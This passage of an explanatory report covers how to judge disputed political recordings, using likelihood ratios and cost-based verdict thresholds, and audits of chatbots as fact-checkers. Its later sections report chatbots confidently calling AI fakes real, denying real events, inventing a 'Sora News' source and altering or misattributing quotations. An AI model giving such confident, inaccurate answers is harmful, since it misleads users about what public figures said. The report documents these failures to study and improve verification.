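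Other differences may matter too. By 2024 people had heard much more about deepfakes, so a false claim of manipulation may have become more persuasive. The German participants couldn't vote for either legislator and mostly didn't know them, whereas about half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to their viewers. Slurring is also easy to fake by slowing a video down. Even after an apology, participants rated one of the two videos 4.1 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" about whether it was manipulated.

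So false claims of fakery clearly help speakers against written reports, but probably help them less against video than the German result suggests. Unfortunately, neither team tested audio alone, and false denials are hardest to disprove when the recording is a leaked call.

### Why the dividend may shrink

Goldstein and Lohn wrote before the 2024 US election, and they list several things that could make lying about a recording less attractive.

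Witnesses are the simplest protection against a false denial, since a candidate who speaks on a debate stage can't plausibly call the footage fake. Provenance metadata could extend some of that protection to events with only one camera, and Goldstein and Lohn consider it more promising than looking for signs of fakery. Nearly three years after they wrote, though, few clips on social media have usable metadata.

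They also want the public to get better at telling true from false, rather than more sceptical about everything. The distinction matters for chatbots too, because one that answers every question about a clip with "this could be AI-generated" helps liars a little each time. News organisations can shrink the liar's dividend by checking recordings before they publish them, since every fake that a reputable outlet airs makes the next false denial more believable.

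The last factor is backlash from parties, donors and voters, who could punish politicians for falsely calling real recordings fake. Goldstein and Lohn doubt that this will deter many, because partisans forgive their own side and a politician whose career is already in danger has little to lose. They also note that politicians with the best reputations are the most likely to get away with a false denial, because the recording seems out of character.

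### Randy Fine's office and Randy Fine

In August 2026 a doorbell camera in Ormond Beach, Florida, recorded a man on a porch looking through the envelopes in a voter's mailbox. Although the video shows an act rather than a remark, a fact-checker weighs the responses to it in the same way. TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Caught Looking Through Homeowner's Mailbox While Campaigning* (2026) reported on 18 August that the office of Randy Fine, a Republican congressman who was canvassing for that day's primary, had confirmed that he was the man. The footage doesn't show him taking anything.

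Two weeks later Fine told a TMZ reporter, "I'm not sure it was even real." The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Cornered on Creepy Mailbox Video* quotes him explaining that he had knocked on 500 doors and didn't remember doing it. He raised the possibility of AI, then added, "I'm not saying it is." When the reporter brought up the confirmation, he replied that his office had only said the man looked like him. In TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Refuses to Admit To Video* (2026), he also said that dozens of fake videos of him were circulating late in the campaign, but conceded that this one could be real.

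None of his answers is a denial. Someone who had done it and forgotten might answer this way, as might someone who hadn't but was unsure, so a fact-checker can learn very little from them. The office's confirmation is much better evidence, because it came within two days of the timestamp on the footage and was embarrassing to give. But Fine disputes what the office said, and TMZ's account is secondhand, so it would be worth asking for the message itself.

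His point about the other fakes is a base-rate argument that would be good for an anonymous clip, but this video's origin is better known. 93.1 Coast Country's *Randy Fine Appears to Look Into Ormond Mailbox While Canvassing* traces it to a local resident's Facebook post, and TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Won't Face Charges Over Mailbox Video, Police Say* (2026) reports that someone called the police about the incident and the homeowner then declined to press charges. A fact-checker could ask the homeowner for the original file, and ask the campaign where Fine was canvassing at 4:55 that Sunday afternoon.

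### When a real video needs defending

Sometimes people don't believe a recording even though the person in it wants them to, as happened with Mel Gibson's podcast clip. Benjamin Netanyahu had to prove that an authentic video was real in March 2026, and Zohran Mamdani's campaign released outtakes for the same purpose.

Insisting that a video is real achieves little, because a campaign that had generated the video would do the same. Outtakes are better evidence. Suppose half of campaigns with real footage would release some outtakes when challenged, and 5% of campaigns that had used AI would fake them. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which would move a viewer from even odds to 91% confidence that the video is real. As video generators get better at producing several matching takes, the 5% will rise and the ratio will drop. Outtakes also come from the same people as the video, so footage from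 a passer-by or a reporter's own camera is worth more. For the same reasons, a prime minister defending a video would do better to appear in front of journalists from several news organisations than to post a second video.

A campaign's failure to release outtakes is only weak evidence that a clip is AI-generated, because the campaign may have deleted them or may not want to dignify the accusation. With the same invented rates, the ratio for not releasing them is 50 / 95, or about 0.53. Outtakes are also only available to people who made a real recording. If a forger invents a private call, the politician has no full recording to release and no camera crew to call as witnesses, and may have nothing to offer except a denial.

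## Combining the evidence and choosing a verdict

In the summer of 2026, a recording attributed to Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator in Michigan who was running for Congress, became a national story. Specialists ran detectors on it, reporters traced its path, and Moss denied it. Fact-checkers therefore had almost every kind of evidence described so far, but none of it settled whether Moss said the words.

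### The clip attributed to Jeremy Moss

In the 25-second clip, a voice says that the whole purpose of "my campaign" is to keep the United States supporting Israel, and that it isn't wrong for American Jews to want to "put Israel first". NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a 'Fabrication'* dates the first known posting to 24 November 2025, on Reddit, and attributes it to Track AIPAC, a group that monitors donations from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Goodwin (2026), in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, a report for The Washington Post, adds that the group says the Reddit forum is an impostor using its name. This matters because a reporter can ask a named group where it got a file. The group's own X account shared the clip in July, but that doesn't show the group knew where it came from.

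Few people noticed the clip until 21 July 2026, when Aisha Farooqi, one of Moss's opponents in the Democratic primary, posted it on X. She told the Post that she couldn't share anything about the clip's origins or who recorded it. On 7 August an advocacy group called the American Independence Project posted the clip with captions claiming that the speaker says Israel uses the United States as a "pawn", though nobody in the clip says that. The group's post drew at least 1.5 million views.

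Moss, who had won the primary on 4 August, then called the recording "manipulated and unsourced" and said it contained "things I never did and never would say". Jewish Insider's *Michigan Dem nominee Jeremy Moss denounces ‘disinformation’ peddling dual loyalty tropes* (2026) reports that the journalist Ryan Grim posted a quotation from the clip that week and removed it after acknowledging that he hadn't verified the recording. On 20 August the streamer Hasan Piker showed his viewers a post containing the alleged words and argued that such statements would eventually lead someone to act against American Jews. Politicians from both parties condemned Piker, and the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, who had campaigned with him, had to distance himself.

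The Post published the views of two specialists in September. Hany Farid ran the clip through a voice model from his company, GetReal Security, and found no evidence of AI generation. He thought it didn't sound spliced and said its metadata suggested an iPhone recording. Henk van Ess reported that Hive's detector had not flagged the clip and that ElevenLabs had said its software didn't make it. Neither specialist could authenticate the clip, say who recorded it, or tell whether the excerpt had lost context that would change its meaning. Neither compared the voice biometrically with known recordings of Moss.

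Moss's denial is also incomplete. He told The Detroit News that the clip was "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication". These explanations differ on whether the clip contains any of his own words. This vagueness counts little against him, since someone who never said the words can't know how a forger produced them. But a spokesperson did not answer when the Post asked whether Moss denies particular statements in the clip. His Republican opponent, Ethan Baker, suggested that the denials might have referred to the false captions.

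Moss won the seat in November. The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish Democrat Jeremy Moss wins Michigan House seat in US midterm election*, a reprint of a Detroit News article, still described the clip only by citing his statement that it was fake, and nobody appears to have authenticated or debunked it since. The right verdict is "unresolved". Adding a percentage would be irresponsible, because nobody has measured the ratios needed to calculate one, and people would repeat the number without its assumptions. The arithmetic below uses an invented candidate, and its results don't apply to Moss.

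### The arithmetic on an invented clip

Suppose a 30-second recording surfaces in which a candidate for governor seems to tell a private meeting that the state's water company will be sold after the election. Detectors find no sign that AI generated it, and the metadata looks like a phone's. But nobody knows who made the recording, it first appeared on an obscure forum, and the candidate calls it "doctored or made up" without giving details.

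An AI fact-checker needs starting odds that a recording is genuine. Suppose its operator has found that half of the secret recordings of candidates in settled cases were genuine, counting all recordings, whether or not they had a known source or the candidate denied them. The starting odds are then even. The fact-checker gives each piece of evidence a range of likelihood ratios instead of a single value.

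| Evidence | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | What the ratio depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean detector results | 1.5 | 4 | How well the tools handle phone audio and new voice generators |
| Phone metadata | 1 | 1.5 | How many forgers copy the metadata or re-record a fake on a phone |
| Unknown and doubtful origin | 0.3 | 0.7 | How many genuine leakers stay hidden |
| Vague denial | 0.4 | 0.8 | How risky a false denial would be |
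| All four multiplied | 0.18 | 3.36 | |

With odds of 0.18 to 1, the probability that the candidate said the words is 0.18 / 1.18, or about 15%. With odds of 3.36 to 1, it is 3.36 / 4.36, or about 77%. So the verdict is "unresolved".

The detector range is modest because speech detectors perform badly on social media clips. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Farid now says deepfakes are good enough to evade tools he created. Detectors do best on fakes from the generators they were trained on, so a ratio near 4 would suit an old clip checked with an up-to-date detector, and a ratio near 1.5 a new clip checked with an old detector.

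The denial warrants a ratio near 0.4 only if many guests attended the meeting and could contradict a lie. Otherwise 0.8 is closer. Some denials are so vague that they warrant a ratio of 1, and using that ratio here would raise the upper figure from 77% to 81%.

A single number would hide most of this uncertainty. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range (so the midpoint of 1 and 4 is 2) gives a probability of 44%, which makes the evidence seem to lean slightly towards a fake. But which way it leans depends on judgements that reasonable people would make differently. The full range overstates the uncertainty, because it takes every judgement at its most extreme at the same time. If each ratio could fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, about nine results in ten would lie between 27% and 62%. The verdict is the same for this narrower range as for the full one.

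The starting point needs the same treatment. Another operator might begin with the 20% used earlier for leaked calls from unknown sources. That figure already reflects the unknown source, so the operator must leave out the ratio for origin. The other three ratios multiply to between 0.6 and 4.8, which turns the starting odds of 1 to 4 into a probability between 13% and 55%, so the clip remains unresolved.

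### When multiplying works

Multiplying the four ratios is legitimate only if the items are conditionally independent. This means that, among cases where the candidate said the words, one item is no more likely to appear when another does, and that the same holds among cases where the candidate didn't. If they are linked, the second ratio has to take the first item into account:

odds after both = odds before × [P(E1 if said) / P(E1 if not)] × [P(E2 if said, given E1) / P(E2 if not, given E1)]

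Here E1 and E2 are the two pieces of evidence. A clean detector result and phone metadata, for example, are linked because a forger who re-records a cloned voice on a phone gets genuine phone metadata, along with room noise that helps the clone get past the detector.

Suppose that forgers re-record half of all false clips in this way. All of those have phone metadata, and 90% pass the detector. Of the other false clips, 20% have phone metadata and 30% pass. Among genuine clips, 90% have phone metadata and 90% pass, with no link between the two. Out of 1,000 clips of each kind:

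- 900 genuine clips and 600 false ones pass the detector, a ratio of 1.5
- 900 genuine clips and 600 false ones have phone metadata, also a ratio of 1.5
- 810 genuine clips and 480 false ones do both, a ratio of about 1.7

Multiplying the separate ratios gives 2.25, but once the detector result is known, the metadata contributes a ratio of only 1.1, which is why its range in the table starts at 1.

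The error grows with the number of linked items. Full Fact's *Is a viral clip of JFK disagreeing with Israeli policy real* describes a video of President Kennedy that three forensic teams each judged "likely manipulated". One team, Recod.ai, divided it into 92 frames, and its tool gave most of them a high probability of being fake. If a system treated 92 such frames as independent evidence, each doubling the odds of a fake, it would multiply the odds by a 28-digit number. But the frame scores all come from one tool analyzing one face in one file. The three teams' findings overlap too, since all of them examined the same file. Full Fact got more independent evidence from the Kennedy presidential library, which couldn't find any audio or transcript containing the remarks. The library's archive doesn't depend on how the video looks.

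Linked pieces of evidence can also be stronger together than the product of their likelihood ratios, if each excludes a different kind of fake. Suppose half of the false clips are AI clones and half are the work of impressionists. A good detector passes 10% of the clones and 90% of the impressionists, while an expert comparison with known recordings of the candidate passes 90% of the clones and 10% of the impressionists. Each test passes 90% of genuine clips and 50% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 3.2, but the true combined ratio is 9, because 81% of genuine clips pass both tests and only 9% of false ones do.

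That result depends on the detector catching clones. If it misses 60% of them, as it might with a noisy phone recording, the two tests together have a ratio of about 2.6. If nine false clips in ten are clones, the voice comparison adds almost nothing. Still, a voice comparison is usually a better next step than a fifth detector.

### The fact that would narrow the range most

When an AI fact-checker can't reach a verdict, it can work out which missing evidence would help. The table continues the example of the candidate for governor, again with invented ratios.

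| New fact | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the candidate said it |
|---|---|---|
| Another detector finds nothing | 1 to 1.3 | 15% to 81% |
| An expert matches the voice to the candidate's | 1.2 to 5 | 18% to 94% |
| A guest hands over the original file, and the host confirms that both the guest and the candidate were there | 20 to 60 | 92% to 99.7% |
| The uploader demonstrates how they made the clip | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.3% to 9% |

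Only the last two facts settle the matter. Both establish where the clip came from, so they replace the ratio for an unknown origin. A voice match widens the range because its own weight is so uncertain. In a case like this one, an audio analysis can rule out some explanations and still leave the main question open, although Farooqi said that "a simple audio analysis" could confirm that the voice was Moss's. Knowing who made the clip would help far more.

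A fact can also settle one question while leaving others open. If a longer version of the candidate's recording showed the candidate playing an opponent in a debate rehearsal, the file would be authentic and the words would be the candidate's, but the candidate would not have promised to sell anything.

### From a probability to a verdict

A probability doesn't determine a verdict without some view of how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the person said the words. "Authentic" is shorthand here for "the person said this", and "fake" for "the person did not say this". Wrongly answering "authentic" costs a, wrongly answering "fake" costs b, and answering "unresolved" costs c, because the user leaves without an answer. The expected costs are:

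- "authentic": (1 − p) × a
- "fake": p × b
- "unresolved": c

Let p be the probability that the recording is authentic, a the harm of calling a fake recording authentic, b the harm of calling an authentic recording fake, and c the harm of giving no answer. "Authentic" is better than "unresolved" when (1 − p) × a is less than c, which means that p is above 1 − c/a. "Fake" is better than "unresolved" when p × b is less than c, which means that p is below c/b. If either mistake is ten times as bad as giving no answer, the system should say "authentic" when p is above 90% and "fake" when p is below 10%.

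Only the proportions between the three costs matter. The cost of "unresolved" must also be fairly low, or the system will never choose it. If a and b are both 10 and c is 5 or more, picking the likelier of the two verdicts never has a higher expected cost than "unresolved".

The two mistakes are often unequal.

| Situation | a | b | c | "Authentic" above | "Fake" below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
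| Both mistakes equally bad | 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| A hateful remark that could bring threats against the speaker | 50 | 10 | 1 | 98% | 10% |
| Apparent evidence of bribery that voters would need to know about | 10 | 50 | 1 | 90% | 2% |
| A harmless joke | 3 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| A user who has to decide today | 10 | 10 | 3 | 70% | 30% |

An Oregon newsroom's mistake shows what b can involve. In October 2026 a video circulated of Nafisa Fai, a candidate for chair of the Washington County commission, speaking in front of an upside-down American flag. Oregon Journalism Project's *Editor's Note, October 20* explains that the newsroom published a story calling the video a "deepfake" that right-wing accounts were circulating to brand Fai, a Somali immigrant, as un-American. A supporter of her campaign had supplied a different video, in which the flag was the right way up. The conflict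 meant that at least one video was misleading, but it didn't show which. Readers raised questions, the newsroom obtained new images, and it retracted the story a day after publishing it.

*Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Somali TV Minnesota had recorded and broadcast the event, so an independent copy already existed. By calling the real video fake, the newsroom falsely accused people who had shared it of spreading a forgery and gave readers a reason to doubt its future verdicts of fakery. Fai later won by 745 votes, and nobody can tell what effect the video or the retraction had on the result.

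The penalty for answering "unresolved" is easy to set too low. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell, told the Post that the difficulty of proving recordings real or fake risks making voters give up on finding the truth. A system that answers "unresolved" too readily adds to that risk. Suppose 900 users ask about quotations that are each 99% likely to be genuine. With the penalties above, answering "unresolved" every time gives a total penalty of 900, while answering "authentic" gives about 90, all from the nine or so wrong answers.

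When p is a range, a cautious system gives a verdict only if the whole range lies beyond the threshold. The range for the hypothetical candidate, 15% to 77%, lies between the 10% and 90% thresholds, so the system would not give a verdict on the clip. The rule also assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that claims it rates 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Operators have to test whether this holds.

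Three verdicts may be too few. Suppose "probably fake" carries a penalty of 4 when the person did say the words, because it leaves room for correction, and 0.3 when they didn't, because a hedged answer is a little less useful than a plain one. With the original penalties of 10 and 1, "probably fake" is the best verdict when p is between about 5% and 19%. By symmetry, "probably authentic" would be best between about 81% and 95%.

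PolitiFact and the German broadcaster DW reached different verdicts on a muffled recording attributed to JD Vance. PolitiFact rated the "leaked audio" claim false. DW got mixed results from its detection tools and relied on Farid, who had tracked down the best available copy. He thought the cadence and intonation didn't match Vance's usual speech, and concluded that the audio was "likely inauthentic". That wording fits the evidence better than "false", since no one had shown who made the clip or how. DW also pointed out that an early post misspelled the name as "Vence", but this is a weak clue because people who share genuine recordings misspell names too.

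### Whether invented numbers are worth using

Nobody has measured most of the ratios in these examples, and a critic could fairly say that multiplying guesses only produces another guess that looks more precise than it is. The same applies to a, b and c. If a newsroom printed "44% likely to be real", readers would think someone had measured that probability, and they would probably remember the number and forget that it came from guesses.

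But a verdict reached without numbers still relies on guesses. A writer who concludes "experts found no sign of AI, so it's probably real" has implicitly given a clean detector result a high likelihood ratio, and readers can't challenge a figure they never see. When the ratios are explicit, two editors who disagree can see that they differ over, say, how often genuine leakers stay hidden, and can then look for past cases. Explicit ratios also make double counting visible.

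Rough numbers can be good enough for a verdict even when they are useless as estimates. For the invented candidate, the product of the four ratios would have to be 50 times as high to bring the lowest odds up to the 9 to 1 that "authentic" requires, and about one-thirtieth as high to bring the highest odds down to the threshold for "fake". So someone can dispute every row of the table and still agree that the clip is unresolved. If a small change in one guess would change the verdict, the system doesn't have enough evidence for that verdict.

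The critic is right that the ranges should be set before the clip exists, because anyone who sets them afterwards can get the verdict they want while appearing rigorous. The critic is also right that the system should keep the numbers internal, at least in disputes over what a living person said, unless its operator has tested them on similar cases.

### Three defaults for disputed clips

Most clips will never receive this much analysis, so a system needs a default for cases with little evidence.

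One option is to trust a recording until there is reason to doubt it. This still works for a speech on a broadcaster's own channel. It also protects people who record wrongdoing, since they don't have to prove that their video is real before anyone takes it seriously. But for unsourced audio, it means that a fake made with a voice generator is presumed real until someone finds a reason to doubt it. Grim's removed post is an example of the problem, because he looked for verification only after publishing the quotation.

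The opposite default is to doubt a recording until somebody shows where it came from. Full Fact's *No evidence audio clip supposedly of Wes Streeting comments about Palestinian deaths* examines a clip supposedly of the British Labour politician, posted by an X account created in June 2024. The poster claimed to have questioned Streeting on the campaign trail. Full Fact found no evidence that the clip was real, and explained that it is hard to prove definitively that a vague, unattributed clip is fake. This one had no identifiable background noise and no names except "Wes". The default puts the burden of proof on the uploader, who knows where the file came from and can usually say so.

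Its drawback is that some genuine leakers can't reveal themselves without losing their jobs. A guilty politician could then dismiss the recording because its source is anonymous. This does less harm if "doubt" means refusing to call a clip authentic than if it means calling the clip fake. Many readers will take "no evidence that it is genuine" to mean "fake", so an AI fact-checker should add that there is no proof of forgery either, if that is the case.

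A third approach is to leave disputed clips to human checkers. They can do things a chatbot can't, such as contact an archive, get an original file from a source, or ask a spokesperson a follow-up question. Full Fact's work on the Kennedy video needed the library's staff and three forensic teams. But human checkers can't examine everything, and they make mistakes, as the Oregon newsroom did. Specialists sometimes examine a recording and still can't authenticate it, as with the Moss clip. If a system says only "fact-checkers are looking into it," users may expect an answer they will never get.

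A workable policy is for the system to trust recordings from an archive or a broadcaster unless something specific counts against them, while still checking for missing context. It should not call an unsourced recording authentic until someone establishes where it came from, or fake until there is positive evidence of fabrication. If a clip is spreading quickly and could do serious harm, the system should refer it to human reviewers and tell the user what it knows in the meantime.

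### Wording the answer

An answer should tell the user whether the doubt concerns the words, the file or the context, because each calls for a different sentence.

| What is wrong or in doubt | Example | A suitable first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The words | Zohran Mamdani's supposed hot-mic remark | "There is no record of Mamdani saying this, and no recording of it has turned up." |
| The file | The Republican advert with Chuck Schumer | "Schumer did say this sentence to a reporter, but the video of him saying it is AI-generated." |
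| The context | Benjamin Netanyahu at the United Nations | "Netanyahu spoke these words, but he was quoting someone he was criticising." |

With the clip attributed to Moss, the speaker, the file and the context are all in doubt. If a user had asked on 5 December 2026 whether it was real, a good answer would have been:

> Nobody has established whether Jeremy Moss said this. The 25-second clip appeared on Reddit in November 2025, and no one has publicly explained where it came from. Two specialists consulted by The Washington Post found no sign that AI made it, but they couldn't confirm that the voice is his or tell what came before and after the excerpt. Moss says the clip is manipulated or fabricated. His spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether he denies particular statements in it. Some posts have captions about Israel using the US as a "pawn", but those words aren't in the clip.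 The most useful new evidence would be the original file, a longer version or an account from someone who was present.

The verdict comes first because many users won't read further. The sentence about the specialists includes both of their findings. If the answer stopped after "no sign that AI made it", most users would conclude that the recording was genuine, and if it mentioned only that the specialists couldn't authenticate the clip, users would suspect a fake. The answer is also firm about the captions, where it can be, and doesn't repeat the most inflammatory lines in full.

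"This could be AI-generated" would have been a poor answer, because it is true of almost any clip and gives the user nothing to check. "Moss denies it" would have been little better, because a bare denial is very weak evidence.

The system should also date its answer and search again each time someone asks. Anyone who asked about the Fai video on 19 October could have received the newsroom's "deepfake" verdict, which the newsroom had withdrawn by the next day. A system that stored and reused that answer would have repeated the mistake after the newsroom had corrected it.

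## How accurate and how well calibrated AI fact-checkers are

The thresholds for choosing a verdict are useful only if the system's probabilities are calibrated. Several organisations have tested whether chatbots reach the right verdict on fake videos and false stories. Far fewer have tested whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy, and nobody appears to have published such a test for attribution claims that come with audio or video.

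### Judging a video that nobody has seen before

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test published in January 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Its analysts used OpenAI's Sora to generate 20 videos, each based on a claim that NewsGuard had already found to be false, and removed the visible watermarks with a free online tool. They uploaded each video to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", for a total of 40 prompts per chatbot. A chatbot failed a prompt if it called the video real, denied that AI had made it, or declined to answer.

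| Chatbot | Failed without the watermark | Failed with the watermark | Disclosed that it can't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Even the watermark didn't always help. Grok described one watermarked video as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist. A communications manager at OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, yet ChatGPT told a tester that a fake video about phones in the UK "does not appear to be AI-generated". A system that can't tell should say so instead of giving a verdict.

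Because of these failure rates, the lack of a warning from a chatbot is only weak evidence that a video is authentic. ChatGPT missed 92.5% of the fakes, so even if it never flagged an authentic video, the lack of a warning would multiply the odds of authenticity by only 1 / 0.925, or about 1.08. For Gemini the limit is about 1.29, so a user who starts at even odds and gets no warning should be at most 56% confident that the video is authentic.

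The test included no authentic videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. It also used only 20 videos, and the scores of Grok and ChatGPT differed by one answer out of 40. Even with these weaknesses, failure rates this high show that the chatbots performed poorly.

### Finding somebody else's debunk

Chatbots did much better in a test that NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported in August 2026. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

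NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began by rejecting the false claim, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. Some of the other answers included useful warnings, but too late. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

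A Google spokesperson objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. That is a reasonable complaint about how strict the scoring was, but a user who reads only the first paragraph of an answer like Meta AI's will believe the story.

NewsGuard's Sora test and the propaganda test produced such different results mainly because the chatbots had different tasks. The foreign narratives in the propaganda test had circulated on websites and social media, and NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of them, so a chatbot could often find the answer by searching. Nobody had posted the Sora videos, so there were no earlier copies or articles about them to find. The chatbots had to judge the picture and sound themselves, which they do badly.

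They could still have searched for the videos' claims, which NewsGuard had chosen because they were provably false. Chomnalez and Marchl noticed that a visible watermark seemed to prompt more thorough searches for fact-checks of the claim. Some of the failures therefore probably happened because the systems didn't search thoroughly enough. An operator can fix those without a better detector by making the system search for the claim whenever a user uploads a clip.

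NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that repeating an audit weeks later gives different results, partly because chatbots begin to cite new debunks. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims then in circulation, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

Full Fact's test separates judging a claim from finding a published verdict. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated from these figures.

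In 14 of the 33 early errors, a model called a fake picture or video real. In ten others, a model assigned real footage to the wrong place, date or event. Several of the 33 concerned what somebody had said. Grok treated an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer responding to criticism of his government as real, and falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". It also wrongly claimed that Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

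Searching for the published fact-check often, but not always, fixed the problem. Five of the six errors made after a fact-check was published repeated earlier errors. In the sixth, Grok corrected its false quotation from Mamdani but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor of New York.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the files themselves. The objection about links is fair, because a model that can't open a post has to guess what it shows. But people do paste links into chatbots, and a good system would reply that it couldn't open the post. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, was involved in seven of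 the 33 early errors. Google's retest also came after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact-checks were probably already online, so it is weak evidence of what a user would have been told on the day a fake appeared.

Searching can make an answer worse when most of the pages it finds repeat a fake. A fabricated news report in the style of the Romanian outlet Digi24 used AI-generated audio of Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, to claim that he had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep" (Euronews, 2025). In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, six of ten chatbots repeated this as fact, and several linked to sites in Pravda, a Russian propaganda network. This is the closest any of these audits comes to testing chatbots on a fake recording of a politician, but it is one case from more than a year ago, and NewsGuard asked the chatbots about the quotation instead of giving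 them the audio.

A single test answer may not show how a chatbot usually responds. In June 2025, hundreds of users asked Grok about an AI-generated news video of a bombed airport. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Grok's replies changed from minute to minute, from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic". An operator can detect this inconsistency by asking the same question ten times. If the operator gets six answers of "real" and four of "fake", the system should not present either as a firm verdict.

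### Real events that chatbots call fake

Hours after the United States captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity's answer suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. A user who uploaded a genuine clip of an official announcing the capture could have received the same reply and concluded that the clip was a deepfake.

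Wired blamed the models' training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the software had more likely failed to start a search the first time. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching is slow and expensive, and companies don't disclose how their software decides when to search.

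Without search, models differ widely in how they respond to questions about events after their training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports refusal rates on such questions from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A refusal doesn't help a user much, but it is far better than a confident denial that the event happened. An AI fact-checker should treat "I have no record of this event" as a reason to search.

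Chatbots also mistake authentic photographs and footage for AI-generated material. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok insisted a genuine photograph of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was AI-generated. In Full Fact's trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, both before and after the fact-check appeared.

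Tests usually don't reveal how often a system calls authentic clips fake, because they draw on claims that fact-checkers have investigated, and nearly all of those are false. *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* gives an extreme example. Of 1,151 video claims from the Turkish fact-checking organisation Teyit, only 124 (10.8%) were true, so software that answered "false" every time would be right about 89% of the time. That software would also help a politician discredit an authentic recording. A test should therefore report the share of authentic clips that a system calls fake separately from the share of fakes that it calls authentic.

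### Quotations that AI assistants get wrong

An AI fact-checker can also misquote someone in its own answer. The largest study of this problem is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in almost half of them.

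The journalists checked the wording and speaker of direct quotations against the sources the assistants had cited. EBU and BBC report that 1,053 answers to the study's core questions contained a direct quotation, and that 12% of those answers had significant errors in one. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity together. These rates are per answer. If a typical answer contained three quotations, and errors occurred independently in each, about 4% of individual quotations would have significant errors.

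In some of the errors, a paraphrase became a quotation. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news organisations had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Perplexity changed a trade union leader's remark about "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, described the country's minerals deal as "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT attributed her words to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the source it cited named Svyrydenko.

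Software could catch the Trudeau and union errors by searching the cited page for the exact words, if the page is in the same language as the answer. It would miss the Svyrydenko error, because the quoted words do appear on the page. To catch that error, the system also has to check the name next to the quotation.

Assistants also mistake a lack of coverage for a denial. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.

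The assistants produced these answers in May and June 2025, so newer versions may do better. In the BBC's part of the study, the proportion of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, which suggests rapid progress. It is harder to tell whether quotations improved, because the two rounds measured them differently. According to Nieman Lab, the BBC's first round found that 13% of quotations taken from its articles were altered or missing from the article cited, while the later 12% is a percentage of answers. A weaker kind of misattribution may be just as common. NPR mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis that found that cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

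### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, a tester collects all the claims that a system rated, say, 80% likely to be true and counts how many are true. If 80 out of 100 are, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, it is overconfident.

The Brier score measures the gap between stated probability and outcome for each claim:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

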